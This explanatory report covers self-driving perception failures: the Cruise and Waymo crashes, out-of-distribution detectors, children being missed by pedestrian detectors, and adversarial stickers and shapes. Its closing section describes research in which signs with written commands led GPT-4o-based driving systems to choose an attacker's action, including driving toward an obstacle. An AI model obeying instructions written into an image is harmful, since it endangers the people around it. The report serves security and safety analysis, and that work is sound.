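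Pulling over after a side impact, such as another car scraping a robotaxi's door, is a reasonable rule because it clears the lane and protects the passengers. But if a person is underneath, the car has to stay exactly where it is. The planner applied the side-impact rule because its description of what had happened was false.

This case doesn't fit neatly into a scheme for classifying object errors, because the software misclassified an event. Telling a person from a box on the road ahead would not have corrected the error. The planner needed information that someone who had just been in front of the car was now probably under it. A tracking program can supply this if it keeps a person on its list after she drops out of view, until there is evidence that she has moved away. Cruise's remedy instead changed the car's response, so that updated cars would remain stationary after a collision like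 this one.

Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) objected in a commentary that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become an unfairly incomplete shorthand for the incident. The objection is fair for the first collision, which a human driver caused, but weaker for the dragging, because the robotaxi moved off with the woman still beneath it.

The case also shows how much diagnosis depends on access to recordings. Cruise said it immediately gave the full video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but the department said it received the footage ten days later, after asking for it, according to Michigan Public (2023). Cruise recalled and grounded its whole fleet of nearly 1,000 cars, and its chief executive left within weeks.

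### What Cruise's documents said about children

A month after the dragging, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about children. According to Gizmodo's summary, the cars had trouble detecting children and did not drive more cautiously when children were nearby. The trouble with detection is a perception failure, but the lack of caution is a failure of response that would remain even if the cars detected every child.

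In one test, Cruise's software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The press accounts don't explain why. The software may have predicted that the dummy would stay out of the way, recognised it too late to stop, or left the car too little room to pass. Each of these problems would need a different fix, but a metric based only on correct labels would count the test as a success in all three cases.

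Cruise staff also used simulations to estimate what their cars would have done without a human behind the wheel, and in one case they could not rule out that the car would have struck a child. According to Futurism, the cars got worse at identifying children while Cruise was trying to fix the problem. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, found it striking that someone could write in a memo that Cruise's cars might hit more children than an average rideshare driver, and that management had apparently decided to keep going.

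Cruise told The Intercept that it treated children as its highest safety priority and that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, has zero risk of collision. Its cars are not known to have hit a child, but a fleet of under 1,000 cars could have had a much higher risk per mile than human drivers and still, by luck, have hit none. The documents are also weaker evidence than a crash investigation. They reached the public through journalists' excerpts, and safety engineers expect a company to write down its worst fears about its own product as part of its safety work.

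### Santa Monica, January 2026

In the clearest case where recognition seems to have worked, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, during drop-off. The girl had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

The Waymo had let out a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, turned left and headed north. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) used video from the car and a school camera to establish where the girl came from. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. She got out of the fifth on the side away from the Waymo, went around its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph before it braked. She came from its left and had crossed most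 of its width when it struck her near its right headlight.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the initial speed and the braking, but it gives neither the impact speed nor the time of detection. Only Waymo has reported those two details, which matter most for judging the perception system.

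Waymo's claims are at least plausible together. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, so the brakes must have come on when the girl was less than a car's length ahead. If Waymo's account is right, the car's sensors had no clear view of her until she emerged, and there was no detection failure or long period of wrong labels like the one in Tempe.

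Waymo also says that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, based on a model of its own that it calls peer-reviewed. It doesn't name the model or give the inputs. If the human braked as hard as the car did, an impact at 14 mph means the human started braking about 0.3 seconds later, which is a plausible gap between a person and a computer. But the comparison seems to put the human in the same situation at the same speed, and a careful parent driving past a line of cars outside a school might have been going slower.

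Braking distance grows with the square of speed. The distance a car needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while the distance it needs to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15² = 225. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph at the point where it began to brake, it would have stopped just short of the girl. A human who reacted 0.3 seconds later would have needed to be driving below about 12 mph to do the same.

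The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but the published figures don't prove it. The car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. It could have left the school zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 metres per second squared. Waymo's logs would show whether the car exceeded 15 mph inside the zone.

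The US regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on 28 January. It covers an estimated 3,067 cars. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also planned to examine how the cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA does not suggest in the notice that the software failed to recognise the girl.

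The car did better than Cruise's on the last of these points. It stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane while a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services. It moved to the kerb only after the worker sent it directions.

In March 2026 the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a separate recall query over Waymo cars and school buses. Outsiders still depend heavily on the company for the facts. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes William Riggs of the University of San Francisco as saying that Waymo had not been very open with its data in recent months, though he was referring to an evening in December when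 its cars blocked streets.

### Which crashes a better classifier would have prevented

Tempe is the strongest candidate. If the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian from the first detection and kept that label, it would have kept her earlier positions and could have predicted that she would cross, with several seconds left to brake. But better classification was probably not the only fix that would have worked. Even with the wrong labels, the software might have braked in time if it had kept her earlier positions each time the label changed, because they showed an object moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's rerun doesn't show which fix would have been enough, because the new software had better labelling, tracking and prediction together.

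Better recognition might also have helped indirectly. With fewer false alarms, Uber would have had no reason for its one-second delay, and the car could have braked at the first sign of an emergency.

A better object classifier would not have prevented the dragging. Of Cruise's problems with children, it would have addressed only those where the software registered a child but gave her the wrong label. Cruise would have needed a better detector for children the software never registered, and a different driving policy where it recognised a child but didn't slow down. It is doubtful at best that a better classifier would have helped with the dummy, because the software did recognise it.

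If Waymo's account is accurate, a perfect object classifier would have made almost no difference in Santa Monica. The car needed to be going slightly slower before the girl came into view. Software can recognise signs that a car should slow down, such as a school, the time of day, a queue of cars and a crossing guard. But that means classifying the whole scene, and the car must then slow down for a child none of its sensors has detected.

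These differences affect any error rate a company reports. If it counts encounters in which the software mislabelled a person, Tempe is one error and Santa Monica is none. If it counts people its cars have hit, each is one error. If it counted the frames the software got wrong, Tempe alone would give dozens of errors, all from one encounter with a woman and her bicycle.

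## Objects and conditions the system was not trained on

An object is out-of-distribution if its type or the conditions around it are unlike those in the training data. Engineers have built many detectors for such objects, so that the car can slow down when its labels are likely to be unreliable. But "out-of-distribution" covers several problems that have little in common, and a detector that works for one may be useless for another.

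### An armchair, fog and a box costume

Suppose the brown object is an armchair that has fallen off a van. If the software has no label for furniture, it cannot identify the chair correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic shift for objects from a class the network was not trained on. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar scan in which a network with a fixed list of labels classified an armchair on the road as "road". This is among the worst possible labels because it marks the armchair as a surface to drive on.

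Even the armchair may not be entirely new to the network. Street images contain many unlabelled objects, such as bins and parking meters, which the usual training procedure treats as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that this trains a detector not to detect them. The training images could include hundreds of chairs outside cafés, and the network would have learned to ignore them.

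A child in fog is a covariate shift, in which the conditions change but the correct label stays the same. The car needs to recognise the child anyway, or slow down because visibility is poor. A warning that the image is unusual adds little when the whole street is in the same fog. Detecting the change also conflicts with a design goal, as the 2025 critique by Li and colleagues describes. Engineers deliberately build networks whose output changes as little as possible when the conditions change, which makes that output a poor indicator of a change.

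Fog degrades recognition of even ordinary objects. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-based detectors on approaches to a stop sign, mostly in a simulator. Fog and a low sun hurt the detectors most, and performance got worse with distance. An approach counted as safe only if the detectors' average score passed a threshold before the car came within its stopping distance. By their formula, a car at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Bad weather can therefore shorten the distance at which the software recognises something while roughly doubling the distance the car needs to stop. The study did not test children, and a stop sign is an easy target because it always has the same shape and colours.

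A child in a box costume is a rare example of a category the system already has, "pedestrian". The weather is also fine, so the distribution has not shifted. Statisticians would call the child an anomaly, an input from a thinly populated part of the same distribution. "Unfamiliar" is the least accurate term for this case, because the sensors record mostly cardboard, which is common on recycling day, and only the combination of a carton and two legs is strange. A detector of unfamiliar objects may well flag nothing, even though mistaking a child for a box is the error that matters most on the residential street.

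### How the detectors work

All the common methods compute a score for each object, pixel or lidar point and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax share. If z_i is the network's raw number for label i, the score is

max over i of exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j),

and the software flags the object as unfamiliar if the score is low. The energy score uses the same raw numbers but does not turn them into shares:

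E = −log Σ exp(z_j).

The software flags the object if E is high, which happens when all the raw numbers are low. The table gives invented raw numbers for a network with three labels.

| Object | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Bicyclist | Highest share | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden child | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.84 | −3.17 |
| Unknown object A | 1 | −4 | −5 | 0.99 | −1.01 |
| Armchair | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | −6.01 |

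The softmax shares depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers, so object A gets a share of 0.99 although it matches no class well. The energy score flags object A, but both methods miss the armchair. The network reports the armchair as a vehicle with a confidence of 0.99, and both scores rate it as more familiar than the child, so any threshold that flags the armchair would also flag the child.

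A network can give an armchair a high confidence score because it has only learned what separates its training classes from one another. If a wide, solid base is enough to tell vehicles from people, the network can classify a wide, solid armchair as a vehicle. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to distinguish trucks from cars, which may confidently classify a dog as a truck.

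Other methods look one step further back. Just before its final layer, a network represents each object as a long list of numbers, called features. Engineers can record the average features μ_c of each known class c and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary. For a new object with features x, they compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

min over c of (x − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)ᵀ,

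which discounts differences in directions where known objects also vary a lot. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar object. This fails if the network never learned the features that would set the object apart. The same critique describes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified those three with 95% accuracy. When the researchers showed it dogs, their features landed almost entirely on top of the cats'. The distance method scored 0.537 on AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5.

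Engineers can also train a network on made-up examples of unfamiliar objects, a method called outlier exposure. Ilyas and colleagues used ChatGPT to list 90 kinds of things that would be unusual on a street, including household items and animals. An image generator then painted them into real street photographs, either on empty stretches of road or in place of existing objects. A second model checked each picture because the generator sometimes painted the wrong thing, such as another car instead of a penguin. The researchers then trained an ordinary detector on 10,702 such images, with one extra class for all unusual objects.

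The lidar equivalent is simpler. Li and colleagues in Melbourne take a patch of road in a real scan, raise some of its points by smoothly varying random amounts, and label the largest lump as unfamiliar. The lumps have no particular shape, so the network can't memorise a few types of object.

The newest group of methods compares objects with written descriptions. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A small network is trained to convert the lidar features of a known object into the numbers CLIP produces for a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." On the road, the software compares each detected object with the stored sentence for each known class and flags the object if it resembles none of them. The method doesn't need examples of unfamiliar objects or a list of them.

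### What 95% detection means

Researchers usually report errors at a threshold that gives "95% detection", which can mean two things. It can mean that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar items, in which case the reported figure is the share of familiar items it flags by mistake. Or it can mean that the detector accepts 95% of familiar items, in which case the figure is the share of unfamiliar items it also accepts. A low figure is good in both cases, but in the second the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar items no matter how low the figure is.

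A false-alarm rate of 5% per object per frame is high for driving. At ten frames a second, it produces an average of one false alarm every two seconds with one familiar object in view, and ten every second with twenty parked cars and bins in view.

The software could raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false flags would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, and a single familiar object would set off an alarm roughly every 13 minutes. But a bush that looks odd in one frame looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so errors tend to last. Many brief alarms then become one long one, and the car may brake for the bush throughout the encounter.

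Unfamiliar objects are rare, so most alarms from a detector built to flag them are false. Suppose one object in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 objects, there will be about 500 false alarms and one real one. The car cannot brake hard for each alarm. It could slow down slightly, but passengers will notice if it does so 500 times for every unfamiliar object.

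### Results for cameras and lidar

Ilyas and colleagues tested their method on photographs of real obstacles that were not in the training data. The table compares one of their detectors with a detector of the same type trained only on known classes. They counted every box the second detector drew on an unknown object as a success, whatever the label.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Found, known classes only | False detections | Found, with synthetic outliers | False detections |
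|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 144 | 474 | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 3,932 | 1,245 | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 6,772 | 419 | 1,222 |

On RoadObstacle, which shows small objects scattered on the road ahead, the ordinary detector found 25% of the objects. Methods that only judge the boxes a detector has already drawn cannot recover the rest. Synthetic outliers raised the share found to 85%, but with about one false detection for every real one. RoadAnomaly is harder because its pictures come from the web and include scenes such as a flock of sheep.

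Average precision, the standard summary measure, combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, and also requires accurate bounding boxes. The best versions of the method scored 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on a third dataset, Fishyscapes, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the best earlier method. Recognition of ordinary objects became slightly worse. In one comparison, average precision fell by 0.9 points for pedestrians and 3.5 points for bicycles.

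For lidar, the most realistic public test is STU, which contains real road hazards as well as buckets, chairs and surfboards that researchers placed on the road. The Melbourne method reached an average precision of 61.3% for individual lidar points, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. At the threshold that catches 95% of the unusual points, it wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary ones, down from 58% but still about 3,300 false points in a scan of 100,000.

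The results for whole objects, which are the relevant ones for a car, are much weaker. When the researchers grouped the flagged points into objects, the method scored 25 out of 100 on panoptic quality, which multiplies a score for finding the right objects (31) by a score for outlining them (80). The object results are probably weaker in part because a large nearby object contributes far more points than a small distant one, so a detector can catch most of the points and still miss many of the objects.

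Kösel and colleagues treated nine of the rarer classes in nuScenes, a large driving dataset, as unknown and trained only on scenes without them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, their language method also accepted 37% or 39% of the unknown ones, depending on the detector. The highest softmax share accepted 45% or 46%, and the energy score, which looks better in theory, accepted 74% or 89%. An older method that trains on artificially stretched and shrunken objects had the best result with one detector, at 37%, but accepted 67% with the other. A company could not safely assume that a method will rank the same on its own detector as it did on another.

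### Whether any method could work

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), extends theorems that the group first published in 2022 on when such detection is possible at all. Let R_in be the share of familiar objects that a rule gets wrong, R_out the share of unfamiliar objects it accepts, and α the share of objects on the road that are unfamiliar. The overall risk is

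R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out.

The algorithm trains only on familiar examples. Detecting unfamiliar objects or conditions is learnable if, in every possible world under consideration, the algorithm's risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest that any available rule could achieve as the number of examples grows.

If familiar and unfamiliar objects can look alike, no algorithm can always learn the best rule for flagging the unfamiliar ones. Suppose the training data include a few brown, boxy shapes that are children in box costumes. If nearly all the brown, boxy shapes the car later meets are crates of a kind it never trained on, the best rule is to flag them. If there are no such crates, the best rule is to accept the shapes as children. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same rule in both. That rule is wrong in at least one case, and more data of the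 same kind would not fix it.

Learning to detect unfamiliar objects can be impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones. In that case, rules built from a standard type of neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for this to help in practice. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

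*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more hopeful analysis. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible distribution of objects, from non-uniform learnability, where the number depends on the distribution and has no upper limit. If familiar and unfamiliar objects don't overlap but may be arbitrarily close, detection may not be learnable even in the weaker, non-uniform sense, which disproves a conjecture by Fang's group. Detection is learnable in that sense if the two kinds of object are separated by more than some known distance τ. In effect, the algorithm accepts anything within τ of an example it has seen and flags everything else. As examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar objects and never reaches an unfamiliar one. If the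 familiar objects also fit within a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough.

Detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks partly because the unknown objects there are often very different from the known ones. Those results are less reassuring for a residential street, because engineers can't verify that difference using only data on familiar objects. A child in a box costume, for example, can look almost the same as a box. Someone may also deliberately alter an object to try to make it resemble a familiar one.

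### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information needed to recognise an unknown one, a broader objection than earlier criticisms of particular scores or benchmarks. A softmax score measures how unsure the network is about which known label to choose, so the network can be unsure about a familiar object that is hard to label and confident in the wrong label for an unfamiliar one.

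They found both errors in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Familiar pictures that showed several things at once scored much like unknown objects, and the AUROC for separating the two groups was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, at the threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, methods based on the raw numbers also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. To find an upper limit for feature-based methods, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector never has both. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult test.

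One common remedy is to compare several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. According to the critique, this becomes less useful as training data grow, because the networks' outputs increasingly agree, even on objects none of them was trained on. Another remedy, adding an extra class for "anything else", works only if the examples in that class resemble what turns up later. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice. The critique lists self-driving as a field where this remedy is unrealistic, because the unfamiliar object is different each time.

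Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about odd inputs, but in the critique's experiments it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. Training a car's network to be unsure about armchairs may therefore make it worse at recognising children in fog or other bad weather. The experiments used tiny images of ten everyday classes, so the size of the effect on a self-driving car's network is unknown. Ilyas and colleagues report only small losses on ordinary street images, but they did not test fog.

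They partly answer the point about the extra class. Of their 90 kinds of synthetic object, 20 also appeared in the test photographs. When they deleted those 20 and retrained, average precision fell by at most 1.5 points with one detector. With another, it fell by 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but deleting 20 kinds that were not in the test photographs instead lowered it slightly more. The detector had apparently learned something more general than a list of 90 objects, perhaps what an isolated object on a road looks like. That would help it detect an armchair on the road but would help little with a child in a costume on the pavement.

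Flawed tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than chance, to a scanned-document benchmark that labeled a class from the network's training data as "unknown". After he removed the class and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. He still did not conclude that the critique of detectors was wrong. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier given the correct answers separated familiar from unfamiliar items far better than any detector without them.

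A car does not need to identify an armchair in its lane if an occupancy method detects that something solid is there. It still has to distinguish a child from other objects at the kerb.

### How often detectors miss children

Unlike armchairs, which may be missing from a perception system's training data, children appear in it under the label "pedestrian", but less often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled 20,115 pedestrians by apparent age in street images from Europe and the United States, and only 591, or 3%, were children. They kept only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so these were meant to be the easier cases.

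The researchers ran eight published detectors on the images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. In the paper's abstract, this gap appears as "20.14% higher", which is easy to misread as a relative difference. In relative terms, the miss rate for children was 85% higher.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
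|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The detectors that were best at finding adults also missed the fewest children, but they had the largest relative gap between the two miss rates. A company that tracked only the overall miss rate would have learned little about children, who make up 3% of the total. With 591 children, chance could move a miss rate of 26% by three or four points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the difference. At night the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, though the main night-time dataset contained only 68 children.

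The study attributes the gap in detection between children and adults to size. A child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and detectors are worse at small objects. A child one metre tall at 30 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 51 metres. If a detector needs a certain number of pixels, the car will have about 40% less distance to react to the child. Size probably accounts for much of the gap, but the study did not compare children with adults who were equally small in the image, so the shortage of children in training data may also matter.

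These figures come from research models that worked on single camera images, without lidar, radar or tracking, so they are not the miss rates of a robotaxi. A car approaching a pedestrian over several seconds gets many more chances to detect them. Miss rates also depend heavily on the score threshold. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that a plain miss rate counts all missed pedestrians equally, although missing one in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car. Still, the result agrees with what Cruise's internal documents reportedly described in a working fleet.

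*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger study, looked at posture. It tested eight detectors, some of them also more recent, on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The miss rate depended heavily on the score threshold. One detector missed 7% of pedestrians when every detection counted and 61% when only those scoring at least 0.75 did. The detectors tended to miss people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or were side-on to the camera, as people about to cross the road often are. Hiding the lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the head. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight, a hidden ankle added about 6 percentage points to the miss rate at a low threshold, and a hidden eye added about 2.

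The study did not measure age, but its findings apply fairly well to a child standing still at the kerb, facing the far side of the road, with a carton in front of her legs. If each of these conditions makes a miss more likely and she is also small, her risk of being missed could be far above the average for children. No published figure covers this combination.

Part of the difficulty is that the usual datasets don't record age. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes this omission, and Li and colleagues had to add age labels by hand. Robotaxi companies have far more images of children than any university and could measure the gap on their own software, but none of them appears to have published the result.

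## Objects altered to fool the system

An adversarial object is an object or marking designed to make a model err. Its designer searches through many possible versions and uses the one the software handles worst. By contrast, an armchair that falls off a van is unfamiliar by accident, and the software may or may not cope with it.

The designer can only make certain changes, because an altered traffic cone still has to pass for a traffic cone. Let x be the original object, S the set of permitted changes, such as small dents, and v the viewing conditions, meaning distance, angle and light. The network f should output the correct description y, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. The worst permitted change is the δ that achieves

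max over δ in S of E_v[ L( f(v(x + δ)), y ) ],

where E_v is the average over viewing conditions. If L is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this maximum is the highest miss rate that any permitted change can produce. An ordinary miss rate also averages over the changes, weighted by how often each occurs on real roads. If the software always misses one version of a cone in a billion and detects all the others, the average miss rate is close to 0 but the maximum is 1.

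Nobody can compute exactly, for a large network, the highest error rate that permitted changes to an object can cause. If an attack works 90% of the time, the maximum is at least 90%. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit, because a better search might succeed. Setting one requires a proof that no permitted change can push the error rate above it.

Some objects mislead software although nobody meant them to. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* describes a van with cyclists pictured on its back doors. Researchers at Cognata, a company that builds driving simulators, found that camera software took the pictures for real cyclists, even though vans and cyclists are both common in training data. A lidar would help because it would measure a flat surface where the camera software reported cyclists.

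### From stickers to shapes

In the best-known early attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The most effective stickers produced the 45 mph label in all 15, and a set that looked like graffiti did so in two thirds. They then filmed the sign from a car that approached from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the network gave the 45 mph label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

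The researchers had built this network themselves, and it distinguished only 17 kinds of sign. They cropped each image around the sign first, so the network never had to locate the sign in a scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group soon showed that the altered signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool them.

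Stickers on an object change what a camera records but barely affect lidar, so a car with both sensors should still detect the object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors at once by altering the object's shape. They targeted networks from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, with full access to the networks.

| Test | Sensors | Distance | Ordinary object detected | Altered object missed |
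|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects rendered into 100 recorded street scenes | Camera and lidar | 7 m | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Real car driven around a 75 cm cube | Lidar only | Varied | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road | Camera and lidar | Equivalent of 3 to 3.5 m | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |

In the rendered scenes, an attack succeeded only if the camera network and the lidar network both failed to detect the altered object. For a traffic cone, the average success rate stayed above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres. The researchers also ran Apollo in a driving simulator, where it hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

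The physical tests are weaker evidence. The real-car test compared a plain box, about the size of a carton at the kerb, with an altered object, a 3D-printed cube of the same size. The result is striking but covers only lidar, because the team lost access to the car before testing the camera. UC Irvine's announcement, *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021), describes this test as if it had covered both sensors. The miniature test included a camera, but at distances too short for a car going 25 mph to stop.

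The cube still reflected the laser pulses, but the network failed to turn the resulting points into an object. An occupancy method, which checks only whether something fills the space, might have done better. The defences the team tried on the networks reduced the attack's success rate only to 66%. By May 2021 the team had warned 31 companies, and 19 had replied that they were looking into the problem.

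### Attacks on cars people buy

An attacker without access to a car's software can design an object to fool a public neural network and hope that it fools the car too. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how often this works in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They chose three published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, that had already worked on networks other than the ones they were designed for.

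The researchers had 30 combinations to test, since the attacks were designed against two public networks and some cars read only one kind of sign. They drove each combination three times. Two worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not designed against. One of the two successes used the method by Eykholt and colleagues, which had a reported rate of only 18.9%.

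The researchers suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the approach has six stages and the attack works 90% of the time in each, independently, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The car only has to detect a fake sign once, so even a fake that works just 10% of the time in each stage succeeds in 47% of approaches.

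Wang and colleagues recalculated older results over a car's whole approach to a stop sign. One method hid the sign 57% of the time when they averaged over distances, but only 6.6% of the time over a whole approach. In this case, the error rate per encounter was lower than the rate per frame.

Memory can't be the full explanation, though, because the car that failed did store signs, and the only car that didn't store them resisted every attack. The tests were also limited. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and with only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing every time. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

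Even an attack that fools the network may not change how the car drives. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patterns against three complete driving programs in a simulator. Patterns meant to make the car stop often worked on more than one program. Patterns meant to steer it out of its lane were less reliable because other parts of the software could override the network. Two of the programs ignored a planned path that pointed too far from the next GPS point on the route. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection in one component but had no effect on the complete system.

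This is a good reason to doubt that someone with a printer could easily cause crashes across many makes of car. It is less reassuring about pedestrians. A car can keep a stop sign in memory because the sign stays in place, and it can use its GPS route to detect a false turn, but neither method can show whether a child is currently standing at the kerb.

The failed attacks also don't set an upper limit on the worst case, because the attackers had no access to the cars' software. There is little evidence that attacks on complete cars either succeed or fail. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and identified the shortage of real-world testing as one of the main gaps. They also found that only a few of the studies examined systems that combine several sensors.

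### Written signs

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can also mislead them with text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the original discovery that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, classify the object as whatever the label said. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the picture contained misleading text.

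Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tried to change driving decisions by adding signs with written commands to street images. They gave the images to DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about a scene before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the system chose the attacker's action in 82% of images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. The signs made much less difference with InternVL, a smaller open model, where the figures were 51% and 33%.

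Another experiment used a small robot car with a second robot blocking its way, so the right decision was to stop. With a printed sign in view, GPT-4o chose to go forward in 88% to 93% of the photographs from the car's camera, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 42% to 54%, up from 17%. One of GPT-4o's written explanations mentioned the other robot and the risk of a collision, which shows that the model had detected the obstacle, but it treated the sign as evidence that going forward was safe and made the wrong decision.

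These were general-purpose models with no special training for driving, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. The percentages also don't apply to Waymo's cars, where a vision-language model is only one of several components.

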